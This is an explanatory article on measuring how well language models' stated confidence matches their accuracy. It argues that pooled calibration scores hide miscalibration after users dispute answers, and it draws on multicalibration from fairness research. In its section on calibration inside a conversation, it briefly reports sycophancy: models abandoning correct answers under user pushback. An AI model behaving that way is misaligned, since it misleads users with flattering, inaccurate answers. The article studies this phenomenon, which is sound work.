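# Context-conditional calibration, and why a single calibration number misleads

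## What calibration means and how a model's confidence is read

A language model that answers a question can also give its confidence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those it gives with confidence 0.6, and so on. Meteorologists used this idea long before computer scientists did. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) gives a plain version for rain forecasts, which are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster announced a 70% chance.

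People want calibrated confidence because they act on it. A clinic might send every machine diagnosis with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor, and that rule protects patients only if diagnoses above 0.9 really are correct more than nine times in ten. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the requirement as an equation:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

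The equation means that, among answers given with confidence c, the proportion that are correct is c. It applies to a collection of answers, so a single wrong answer at confidence 0.8 does not violate it. As Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a calibrated model that is 70% confident will still be wrong 30% of the time.

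### Measuring calibration

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers can't check the equation at each confidence value. They sort the answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, where accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The usual diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

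Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ the number in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.9 and another 100 with confidence 0.6. It gets 75 of the first group right and 60 of the second. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.075, which many papers would report as 7.5%.

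ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives an example in which nine predictions from an image classifier have an ECE of 0.104 with five bins of equal width. The same predictions in ten bins give about 0.18. Researchers also draw the bins differently. Guo and colleagues made them equally wide, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions in each. ECEs from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable, and comparisons within a single study are more reliable.

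The Brier score does without bins. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, takes the difference between that outcome and the confidence, squares it, and averages over all answers:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A model that reports 0.5 for everything scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination alone is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

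In an invented example, three models answer the same 200 questions, 100 easy and 100 hard. Each gets 95 of the easy questions and 45 of the hard ones right, for a total of 140. The models differ only in the confidence they report.

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

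The model that always reports 0.70, its average accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to double-check. The model that reports 0.99 and 0.89 ranks its answers as well as the one that reports 0.95 and 0.45, but its confidence is far too high on the hard questions. An engineer who has measured the accuracies can fix this by relabelling 0.99 as 0.95 and 0.89 as 0.45. Relabelling can't help the model that always reports 0.70, because it gives easy and hard questions the same confidence.

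Real models can do badly on both. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, prompted a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to state its confidence on grade-school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65.1% of its answers were right, and its AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. The result depends heavily on how confidence is read. When the researchers instead used the probabilities the model had assigned to the text of its answers, the AUROC on problems from the same set was 0.84.

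### Ways of reading confidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. That leaves several places to look for confidence. Five methods recur in the literature:

- Verbalized confidence: the researcher asks the model to state how sure it is, in words or as a number from 0 to 100, and converts the reply to the 0-to-1 scale.
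- Sequence likelihood: the researcher takes the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer and computes their geometric mean, so that a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √0.36 = 0.6.
- P(True): the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability the model gives to "true".
- Agreement among samples: the researcher puts the same question to the model many times, say 20, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of replies that match the answer.
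- Activation probe: the researcher trains a small classifier to predict, from the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an answer, whether the answer is correct.

Verbalized confidence and agreement among samples need only the model's text, so they work on any chatbot. Sequence likelihood and P(True) require the token probabilities, and a probe requires the model's internals, which outsiders can access only when the developer publishes the weights.

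None of these numbers is guaranteed to match the probability that an answer is correct. Sequence likelihood measures how probable a particular wording was, and a model can split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence that means the same thing. Agreement among samples is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake every time. A probe trained on one set of questions may not work on others. A calibration test checks whether a number behaves like a probability of correctness, and the result applies only to the method and model tested. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) ran four of these methods on the same conversations and found that they can disagree about the same answer.

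Confidence in this sense is always confidence in a particular answer. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty, which is the spread of a model's belief over all the answers it might give, but many authors use the two words loosely.

### What earlier work found

Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks for classifying images and documents were poorly calibrated and typically overconfident. They corrected most of the miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one constant fitted on separate data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that later studies corroborated some of these findings. Temperature scaling became a standard baseline.

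Research on calibration in language models starts with Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced P(True) and found that their larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The same models looked badly miscalibrated after further training on human feedback, although a temperature adjustment largely fixed that on three tests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended this research to open-ended answers. It measured confidence by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and seeing how far they agreed. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before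 it answered.

Commercial assistants have gone through that kind of further training, so nobody can assume they are well calibrated, and their developers rarely publish evidence on it. GPT-4's technical report included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metric in the technical reports of later major releases, through GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6.

### Calibration inside a conversation

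Most of this work scored answers to single questions, outside any conversation. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model answers Canberra, with a stated confidence of 0.9. The user replies that this is wrong and the capital is Sydney. The model apologizes and answers Sydney, with a stated confidence of 0.85.

The question stayed the same, but the context changed. Context here means everything in the conversation besides the question itself, such as an objection, a suggestion, the user's tone, a remark that the stakes are high, or the model's own earlier replies. The user's second message is an example of pushback, which is any message that disputes the model's answer, whether or not it offers another. Tran's experiments include both kinds. Some messages offer a replacement answer, and one is only "I think that's wrong".

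The switch to Sydney looks like sycophancy, a model's tendency to move toward what the user says or seems to want, whether or not it is true. Sharma and colleagues, in work that Tran reviews, traced this tendency partly to human raters who reward agreement during training. But one switch is weak evidence of sycophancy, because models should also change wrong answers when corrected, as when a model answers Sydney and the user corrects it to Canberra. A sycophantic model gives way about as readily to false objections as to true ones. Confidence can also shift without pressure from the user. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) treats shifts that come from a model's own previous outputs as a separate phenomenon, and tests for them with follow-up questions that neither agree nor disagree.

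In the exchange about Australia, the model's answer changed from right to wrong, so it became less accurate. Many experiments on pushback measure only accuracy. One conversation cannot show whether the model was also miscalibrated when it reported 0.85. Testing that would take many conversations, for example 1,000, in which a user had disputed the answer and the model then reported 0.85. If 850 of those final answers were correct, the model would be calibrated at that level in that context, however many answers it had changed. If only 500 were correct, it would be overconfident by 0.35.

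Context-conditional calibration is the requirement that this hold in each context separately:

P(correct | confidence = c, context = k) = c, for every c and every k.

Since no two conversations are identical, k has to stand for a type of context, such as "the user disputed the answer and named another", that is broad enough to contain many answers. How demanding the condition is depends on which types are chosen. (Fairness researchers impose a condition of the same form on groups of people.) In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) define the types by position in the conversation and require a model to be calibrated at its first reply, its second, and each one after that.

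A calibrated model's confidence should change when its accuracy changes. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a city from clues given one at a time: it is in Asia, it is inland, its climate is tropical, it is in Southeast Asia. Each clue rules out candidates, so accuracy should rise, and a calibrated model's confidence must rise with it. Pushback from users can have the opposite effect. If a model gets 80% of its answers right before users object and 55% afterwards, because it abandons many correct ones, its average confidence should drop from 0.80 to 0.55. If it kept reporting 0.80, it would be overconfident. Another model might keep every answer, and therefore its 80% accuracy, but lower its confidence to 0.55 out of apparent deference, which would make it underconfident. Judging whether a change in confidence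 reflects good calibration therefore requires measuring accuracy in the same context.

A model that is calibrated in every context is also calibrated overall, because the answers it gives at confidence c come from groups that are each correct at rate c. But a model can be calibrated overall and miscalibrated in every context, because overconfidence in some contexts can offset underconfidence in others.

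## How a pooled calibration score hides errors, and how to measure each context

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and reports a confidence of 0.80 every time. The user raises no objection on 750 questions, and 630 of those answers (84%) are correct. The user disputes the model's first answer on the other 250, and 170 of the final answers (68%) are correct. In total, 800 of the 1,000 answers (80%) are correct. This matches the reported confidence, so the pooled ECE, computed over all the answers together, is 0.

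The model is still miscalibrated in both contexts. It is underconfident by 4 points when nobody objects and overconfident by 12 points after pushback. These errors cancel in the pooled figure because the overconfidence is three times as large but affects a third as many answers. An engineer who relied on the pooled figure would expect 50 mistakes among the 250 disputed answers, but there are 80.

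The cancellation depends on how often users object. If a share q of the answers come after pushback, the model's overall accuracy is 0.84 − 0.16q. Its signed calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is 0.16q − 0.04, where a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Share of answers after pushback | Overall accuracy | Signed gap | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
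| 50% | 76% | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 72% | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 68% | +0.12 | 0.12 |

The model is the same in every row. If an experiment asks each question, records the answer and then disputes that answer once, it produces the half-and-half mix, and its pooled ECE would be 0.04. Logs from a product whose users object one time in ten would give a pooled ECE of 0.024, with the error in the opposite direction.

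### Pooling can lower the measured error but not raise it

The example is not a freak. Let nₘₖ be the number of answers that fall in confidence bin m and context k, let gₘₖ be their mean confidence minus their accuracy, and let n be the total number of answers. When the contexts share a bin, the bin's overall gap is the average of the contexts' gaps, weighted by how many answers each contributes. So

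pooled ECE = Σₘ | Σₖ (nₘₖ / n) gₘₖ |

weighted average of the per-context ECEs = Σₘ Σₖ (nₘₖ / n) |gₘₖ|

Pooled ECE differs from the weighted average only in that it adds up the contexts' errors before taking the absolute value. By the triangle inequality, |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, so pooled ECE never exceeds the weighted average. The two are equal only if, in every bin, all the contexts err in the same direction. In the example, the weighted average is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.06, while pooled ECE is 0.

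Pooled ECE can't exceed the ECE of the worst context, because an average can't exceed its largest value. If pooled ECE is high, at least one context has an ECE at least that high, but you can't infer any particular context's ECE from a low pooled score.

The result requires the pooled and per-context scores to use the same bins. If the pooled score uses narrow bins and each context's score uses one wide bin, errors can cancel inside the wide bin, so the per-context scores may be lower than the pooled score.

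Errors can cancel inside a bin even when all the answers come from one context. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error and can be far lower. For any set of bins, the paper constructs a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In one of its experiments, an image classifier had a measured calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Separating answers by context also makes the groups finer, but along a different dimension from confidence.

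### The case for one number

A pooled calibration score of 0 is useful to someone who sees only "0.80" and not the conversation, because 80% of the answers given with that confidence are correct. An auditor whose database stores confidence but not transcripts is in this position. So is a manager who wants to know how many errors to plan for, since the model's confidence correctly implies 200.

Pooling also reduces noise, since an accuracy estimated from 1,000 answers has half the sampling error of one estimated from 250. And it makes models easier to compare. If each model has a separate score for each of twenty contexts, different models will probably score best in different contexts, which makes it harder to choose one.

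These advantages last only while the mix of contexts stays the same. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring multi-calibration* that good overall calibration guarantees nothing once the examples are weighted differently. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) note in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* that the proportions of subgroups often change when data shift from one setting to another. Such a change can even reverse the ranking of models. A rival model that is overconfident by 0.03 in both contexts has a larger pooled error than the model in the example when a quarter of answers come after pushback (0.03 against 0), but a smaller one when half do (0.03 against 0.04).

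A more basic limit is that the people in a conversation usually know its context. For a user who has just disputed an answer, the relevant figure is 68%, even though the model is underconfident with other people. The software around the model also has the transcript, so there is little reason for it to treat a disputed 0.80 and an undisputed 0.80 alike.

### Measures that keep contexts apart

The simplest alternative is to compute ECE within each context k, over the nₖ answers it contains:

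ECEₖ = Σₘ (nₘₖ / nₖ) × |accuracyₘₖ − mean confidenceₘₖ|

In the example, this gives 0.04 and 0.12. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang and colleagues apply the formula with the conversation turn as the context. They write ECE@T for the ECE of all answers at turn T and ECE@D for the pooled ECE over every turn in the dataset. On trivia questions, the sequence likelihood of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an ECE of 0.064 at the first turn, 0.264 after one attempt at persuasion, and 0.094 over the whole dataset.

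ECE@D averages over a mix of turns that depends on when each conversation ends. The simulated user objects until the model changes its answer, which ends the conversation. A model that changes its answer at the first objection contributes as many second turns as first turns, while one that keeps its answer for longer contributes many later turns. The ECE@D scores of these two models therefore average over different mixes. The stopping rule also affects ECE@3 and later figures, because a question reaches turn 3 only if the model kept its answer at turn 2.

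When there are many contexts, the cautious way to summarize their ECEs is to report the largest, maxₖ ECEₖ, called the worst-group ECE. It is 0.12 in the example. This measure treats a context with 15 answers the same as one with 15,000. Two other definitions give larger contexts more weight.

Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a standard definition from research on multicalibration, which means approximate calibration within every group of a specified collection. Translated to answers and contexts, it is

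error = max over c and w of | E[ c × w(confidence) × (outcome − confidence) ] |

Here the outcome is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. The variable c is 1 for answers in a given context and 0 for all others, and w is a function that selects or weights confidence levels. If the only context includes every answer and w may take any values between −1 and 1, the formula gives ordinary ECE without bins. The average E is taken over all the answers, not just those in the context, so each context's gap is multiplied by its share of the data. In the example, both contexts score 0.03 (0.75 × 0.04 and 0.25 × 0.12).

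Guy and colleagues, at Meta, chose a measure in between. For each group, they sort the predictions by confidence and find the range of confidence over which the errors add up to the largest total. That total divided by the size of the group is the Kuiper statistic. They divide the statistic by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in that group, rescale the result so that the full dataset has weight 1, and take the maximum over groups. When every answer has the same confidence, as in the example, the Kuiper statistic is the size of the gap, and the scaling multiplies it by the square root of the group's share of the dataset.

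| Measure | Weight of a context with share s | No objection | After pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group ECE | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Measure of Guy and colleagues | √s | 0.035 | 0.06 |
| Definition used by Futami and Ishida | s | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The best weighting depends on the purpose. Weighting by s measures how much a context adds to the total error, while weighting by √s measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. For a user already in the context, only the unweighted gap matters, however rare that context is.

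Turn number is a crude guide to context when conversations differ in length. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, in which Zhang and colleagues gave models clues one at a time, divides each turn's number by the conversation's total number of turns. It then sorts the answers by that fraction into B levels and computes an information-level ECE, or InfoECE:

InfoECE = (1/B) Σ_b |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

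Unlike ECE, InfoECE has no confidence bins. Suppose that at some level half the answers have confidence 0.9 and half have 0.5, and that 70% of each half are correct. The level's gap is 0, but its ECE is 0.2. InfoECE can therefore be lower than the average of the levels' ECEs, though the same triangle inequality means it is never higher. Its values are not comparable with those of ECE@T. InfoECE also requires knowing the conversation's final length, so it suits analysis afterwards but not live monitoring.

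The signed gap answers a different question, namely in which direction the model errs and why. For context k it is Gₖ = mean confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ, and a change in it splits exactly into two parts:

change in signed gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

In the example, the gap (confidence minus accuracy) rises from −0.04 on undisputed answers to +0.12 on disputed ones. The whole 0.16 increase comes from lower accuracy, since confidence stays the same. Another model could show the same increase with constant accuracy and a 0.16 rise in confidence, and it would need a different remedy. An experiment that reports only accuracy gives one of the two terms needed to calculate the gap, and one that reports only how often answers change gives neither.

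Like InfoECE, the signed gap lets errors at different confidence levels cancel, so it can't replace ECE. But it is much easier to estimate because it doesn't involve an absolute value.

### Why small groups look worse

A perfectly calibrated model that reports 0.80 will rarely get exactly 80% of a sample right. If it gets 78%, the absolute gap is 0.02, and if it gets 82%, the absolute gap is also 0.02. Signed gaps would average out over many samples, but absolute gaps can't. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the distribution of possible gaps over at zero. If the true gap is e and its estimate has standard error σ, the average measured gap is approximately

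σ√(2/π) × exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a perfectly calibrated model e is 0, and the expression reduces to σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. With n independent answers at confidence 0.80, all in one bin, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.4/√n. The expected gap is then about 0.010 with 1,000 answers, 0.020 with 250 and 0.082 with 15. (The normal approximation is slightly off for so few answers; the exact figure for 15 is 0.080.)

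Real miscalibration is hard to detect against that background. If the model's true accuracy is 68%, as in the pushback context, the gap measured from 15 answers will average about 0.14. A single result of 0.10 could easily come from a calibrated model or this one. With 250 answers, the true gap of 0.12 is about four standard errors from zero, and the bias is negligible.

Using more bins makes the noise worse, since each bin is a smaller sample. If 250 answers fall evenly into ten bins and the model's accuracy is around 80% in each, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.06. Splitting by context has the same effect. Dividing 1,000 answers from a perfectly calibrated model into four contexts of 250 doubles the expected average error from 0.010 to 0.020. So a per-context average above the pooled ECE is, by itself, weak evidence of hidden miscalibration, because sampling noise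 is bound to produce some excess.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues showed this bias in data from 40,830 heart attack patients. They fitted a model that predicts death within 30 days, kept it fixed, and measured its average calibration error on random samples of different sizes. The error averaged 0.0130 with 500 patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged about 0.0120 with 500 patients, so nearly all of the apparent error in the small samples could be noise. They warn that this can distort comparisons between ethnic groups, because the smallest group may be less than a tenth the size of the largest. Comparisons between rare and common types of user message can be distorted in the same way.

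Picking the worst of many groups adds a further bias. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 0.80 in twenty contexts, with 250 answers in each, the largest of the twenty gaps between confidence and accuracy will average roughly 0.055. With 15 answers in each, it will average about 0.22, which looks like severe miscalibration.

Guy and colleagues found this in real data. They predicted whether Californian households owned a tablet computer, and looked for the worst of up to 1,000 subgroups, some with as few as ten members. Recalibrating the predictions improved their scaled measure from 0.057 to 0.017, but the unscaled maximum worsened from 0.41 to 0.53. Chance alone would have produced values of about 0.20 and 0.19 in the subgroups that came out worst. They concluded that the unscaled measure was useless.

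They acknowledge that their scaling suppresses large errors in small groups while the overall calibration is still poor. A gap of 0.30 in a context with 2% of the answers would count as only 0.04. For conversations, it seems better to report each context's unscaled gap with an interval around it, and to keep the scaled maximum for choosing which contexts to examine more closely.

Futami and Ishida show, for data with incomplete labels, that the error in estimating the worst weighted calibration gap grows slowly with the number of groups. The weighting multiplies each group's gap by its share of the data. For a finite set of groups and confidence tests, the error grows with √(log(2 × groups × tests) / n), where n is the sample size. Going from 10 combinations of group and test to 1,000 makes this term only about 1.6 times as large. But the weighting keeps small groups from dominating the worst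 case, so the result doesn't mean that a researcher can measure the raw gap in a context with 15 answers.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known calibration errors to estimate how many answers are needed to detect miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. These thresholds apply to tests based on binned errors, which have to look for miscalibration of any shape. A signed gap needs much less data because it uses all of it for one comparison. In the example, the 750 undisputed answers give a gap of −0.04 with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to −0.01, which is enough to show that the model is underconfident there.

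### Correcting the estimates

One way to correct the bias is to estimate and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues took a simple formula for doing this with squared errors from meteorology. The usual estimate, called the plug-in estimate, adds up (confidence − accuracy)² over the bins, weighted by bin size. The debiased estimate subtracts accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (nₘ − 1) from each squared gap, where nₘ is the number of answers in the bin.

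For the 250 disputed answers, the squared gap is 0.0144 and the correction is about 0.0009. Subtracting the correction and taking the square root gives 0.116, close to the original 0.12. With only 15 answers, 11 of them correct, the squared gap would be 0.0044 and the correction 0.0140. The result would be negative, so there would be no evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for a reasonable estimate grows with the number of bins for the plug-in method, but only with the square root of that number for the debiased method.

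ECE uses absolute errors, for which no equally simple formula exists. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating data by drawing new accuracies at random around the observed ones. They compute the average ECE of the simulated data, and subtract its excess over the original ECE from the original. They call the method a heuristic, but in their tests on image classifiers it came much closer to the true value than the plug-in estimate did.

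Sadatsafavi and colleagues explain why such corrections tend to fall short. The simulation treats the observed gap as the true one. If the true gap is zero, the observed gap is almost always larger, and folding has less effect on larger gaps, so the simulation underestimates the bias. They instead look for the true errors that would produce the observed ones on average. Their best-performing version shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. In the heart attack data, it cut the error measured with 500 patients from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still above the 0.0039 it gave with 32,000. It can overcorrect when miscalibration is real and the bias is small.

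Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than the more common equal-width bins. They also proposed increasing the number of these equal-sized bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. In a test on ten image classifiers, ECE computed this way correctly identified the best of three recalibration methods seven times, compared with three times for standard ECE. The debiased estimate did better when the model was perfectly calibrated.

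Their rule assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. That seems reasonable for image classifiers but less safe after pushback, when a model may report high confidence in a wrong answer it has just taken from the user. Bins with equal numbers of answers in each context are also in tension with the inequality, because their boundaries will differ between contexts. A workable compromise is to set the boundaries once, on the pooled answers, and use them in every context.

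### Comparing contexts fairly

Even a precise estimate can mislead about causes. Users probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones in real conversations, so accuracy would be lower among disputed answers even if the objections had no effect on the model. The model in the example would still be overconfident in that context, and a user would be right to discount its 0.80, but nobody could conclude that pushback had caused the overconfidence.

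Researchers need to ask the same questions in every context, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. They can save the conversation after the model's first answer and continue it in several ways, with an objection in one copy and a different message in another. Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers 250 questions with and without pushback, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 68% because 45 answers go from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The standard error of the fall is 2.6 percentage points. With two separate sets of 250 questions it would be 3.8 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would take about twice as many questions in each set.

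In their study of clues, Zhang and colleagues went further and replayed the same recorded conversations to every model, so no model's replies could affect the messages that followed. This keeps the context identical but makes the test somewhat less realistic, since each model continues a conversation it didn't take part in.

An objection also makes the conversation longer and asks the model to respond again, and either of these could shift its confidence. A control conversation with a neutral follow-up can measure that shift. Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest clue in a guessing game with the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes", which carried no information. This placebo changed average confidence by a statistically significant amount in 18 of 40 combinations of model, game and method, while a real clue did so in 27. In a city-guessing game, Llama 3.1 8B's P(True)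 rose from 0.74 to 0.85 after the placebo and to only 0.83 after a real clue. Without the control, the rise after the clue would have looked like a response to information.

The effect of pushback on calibration is therefore the signed gap after an objection minus the signed gap after a neutral follow-up. If a neutral request to answer again lowered the example model's accuracy from 84% to 81%, with confidence still at 0.80, its gap would go from −0.04 to −0.01. The objection would then account for 0.13 of the total 0.16 change. But a neutral message is hard to design. "Are you sure?" suggests some doubt, and even the placebo's "Yes" is a mild endorsement.

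Reusing questions can make an accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 50 questions with 20 wordings of the same objection and collects 1,000 answers. If the model's success depends mostly on the question, those answers are far from independent. In the extreme case, where all 20 answers to a question are right or all are wrong, the 1,000 answers provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. The standard error of an 80% accuracy is then 0.057, but a calculation that treats all 1,000 answers as independent would give 0.013.

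The remedy is to resample whole questions. The researcher draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all of each drawn question's answers from every context. The researcher then recomputes the measure, repeats this a few thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because each question's answers stay together, the interval accounts for both their dependence on each other and the pairing between contexts.

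For ECE and other absolute measures, resampling adds the folding bias again. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that every resampled dataset has its own upward bias, which shifts the whole interval up, so it can never include 0 even when the model is perfectly calibrated. They propose correcting the estimate inside each resample, but haven't yet tested whether the resulting intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Signed gaps don't have this problem, since their resampled values can fall on either side of zero.

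## What fairness research established about calibration within groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine an algorithm that forecasts rain in two cities a year ahead. For each of ten winter days, it gives city A an 80% chance of rain and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are calibrated in both cities. An algorithm that forecast 50% for every day in both cities would also have been calibrated over all 20 forecasts, since it rained in ten of the 20 cases, but its forecasts would have been 30 points too low in A and 30 points too high in B.

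Fairness researchers worry about the same failure across groups of people rather than cities. A bank's model can predict repayment correctly on average while underrating applicants from one community. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring the model to be calibrated for each group, just as context-conditional calibration requires it for each context. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that without this condition, whoever uses the score has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. For example, a lender would have a reason to do so if 60% of applicants who score 0.7 repay in one group and 80% in another.

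### Multicalibration

Predictions can be calibrated within a few large groups and still be wrong about the members of those groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which half the members are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated for the group, even though the prediction is off by 0.5 for every member.

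Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group of a collection C. The collection may contain thousands of groups, and they may overlap. A predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if, for every group S in C and every value v,

| v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v | ≤ α

The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some combinations of group and prediction contain too few people to check.

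The collection can't include every possible group. Once the loans have fallen due, an auditor can always pick out the people who repaid and object that the model's predictions for them were too low. Some of them were lucky, and nobody could have identified them beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a simple computation can recognize from the data available at prediction time, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes. In a conversation, cases where the user has disputed the answer could form such a group, but cases where the answer later turned out to be wrong could not.

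A model can be calibrated in each context and still be miscalibrated where contexts overlap. Suppose a model always reports 0.80 confidence, half of its users dispute the answer, and half (independently) mention high stakes. Its accuracy is 90% when both or neither happen and 70% when exactly one does. Accuracy is then 80% among the disputed answers and 80% among the high-stakes answers, so the model is calibrated in each context, but it is off by 10 points in all four combinations. An audit would find this only if it checked the combinations.

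### The algorithm and why it stops

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that achieves multicalibration by adjusting predictions. Translated to answers and contexts, it works like this:

1. Start with any confidence scores. The paper starts with 0.5 for everything, but a model's own scores will do.
2. Take a context from the list and a narrow band of confidence, and collect the answers that belong to both. Skip the set if it is too small.
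3. Subtract the set's mean confidence from its accuracy.
4. If the difference is larger than the tolerance in either direction, add it to the confidence of every answer in the set, stopping at 0 or 1.
5. Go on through all the contexts and bands, repeatedly, until no gap exceeds the tolerance. Then give all the answers in each band the band's average confidence.

A shift that corrects one context can spoil another that overlaps it, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks squared error. Suppose a set holds a share s of all the answers, and its accuracy minus its mean confidence is g. Adding g to every score changes the average squared error within the set by

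mean of (outcome − confidence − g)² − mean of (outcome − confidence)² = −2g × g + g² = −g²

The overall squared error therefore falls by s × g². The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so the number of shifts is limited. If the algorithm only adjusts sets with at least 1% of the answers and gaps of at least 0.05, each shift lowers the error by at least 0.000025, and there can be no more than 40,000 shifts. The paper's proof measures distance from the true probabilities and allows for noise in the estimated gaps. That makes the guaranteed progress per shift smaller, but still above a fixed minimum.

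In the earlier example, in which a model reports 0.80 for 250 disputed and 750 undisputed answers, two shifts calibrate both groups. Moving the disputed answers from 0.80 to 0.68 lowers the mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.12² = 0.0036, and moving the rest to 0.84 lowers it by 0.75 × 0.04² = 0.0012. The Brier score improves by only 3%, from 0.1600 to 0.1552, even though the confidence in disputed answers was off by 12 points.

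With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would correct the disputed answers but not the others, whose gap is only 0.04. Calibration would improve on the disputed answers and stay the same on the others, but pooled ECE would rise from 0 to 0.03 because the two errors would no longer cancel. A developer who tracked only pooled ECE would therefore reject the correction.

Unlike many other fairness requirements, multicalibration sacrifices little predictive accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can have a squared error within 6α of that of the best predictor in any given set. This bound is loose, since at α = 0.05 it allows an extra error of 0.30, more than the 0.25 Brier score of a model that always predicts 0.5. The shifts used to achieve multicalibration give a better reason to expect little loss, because every large correction improves the predictor.

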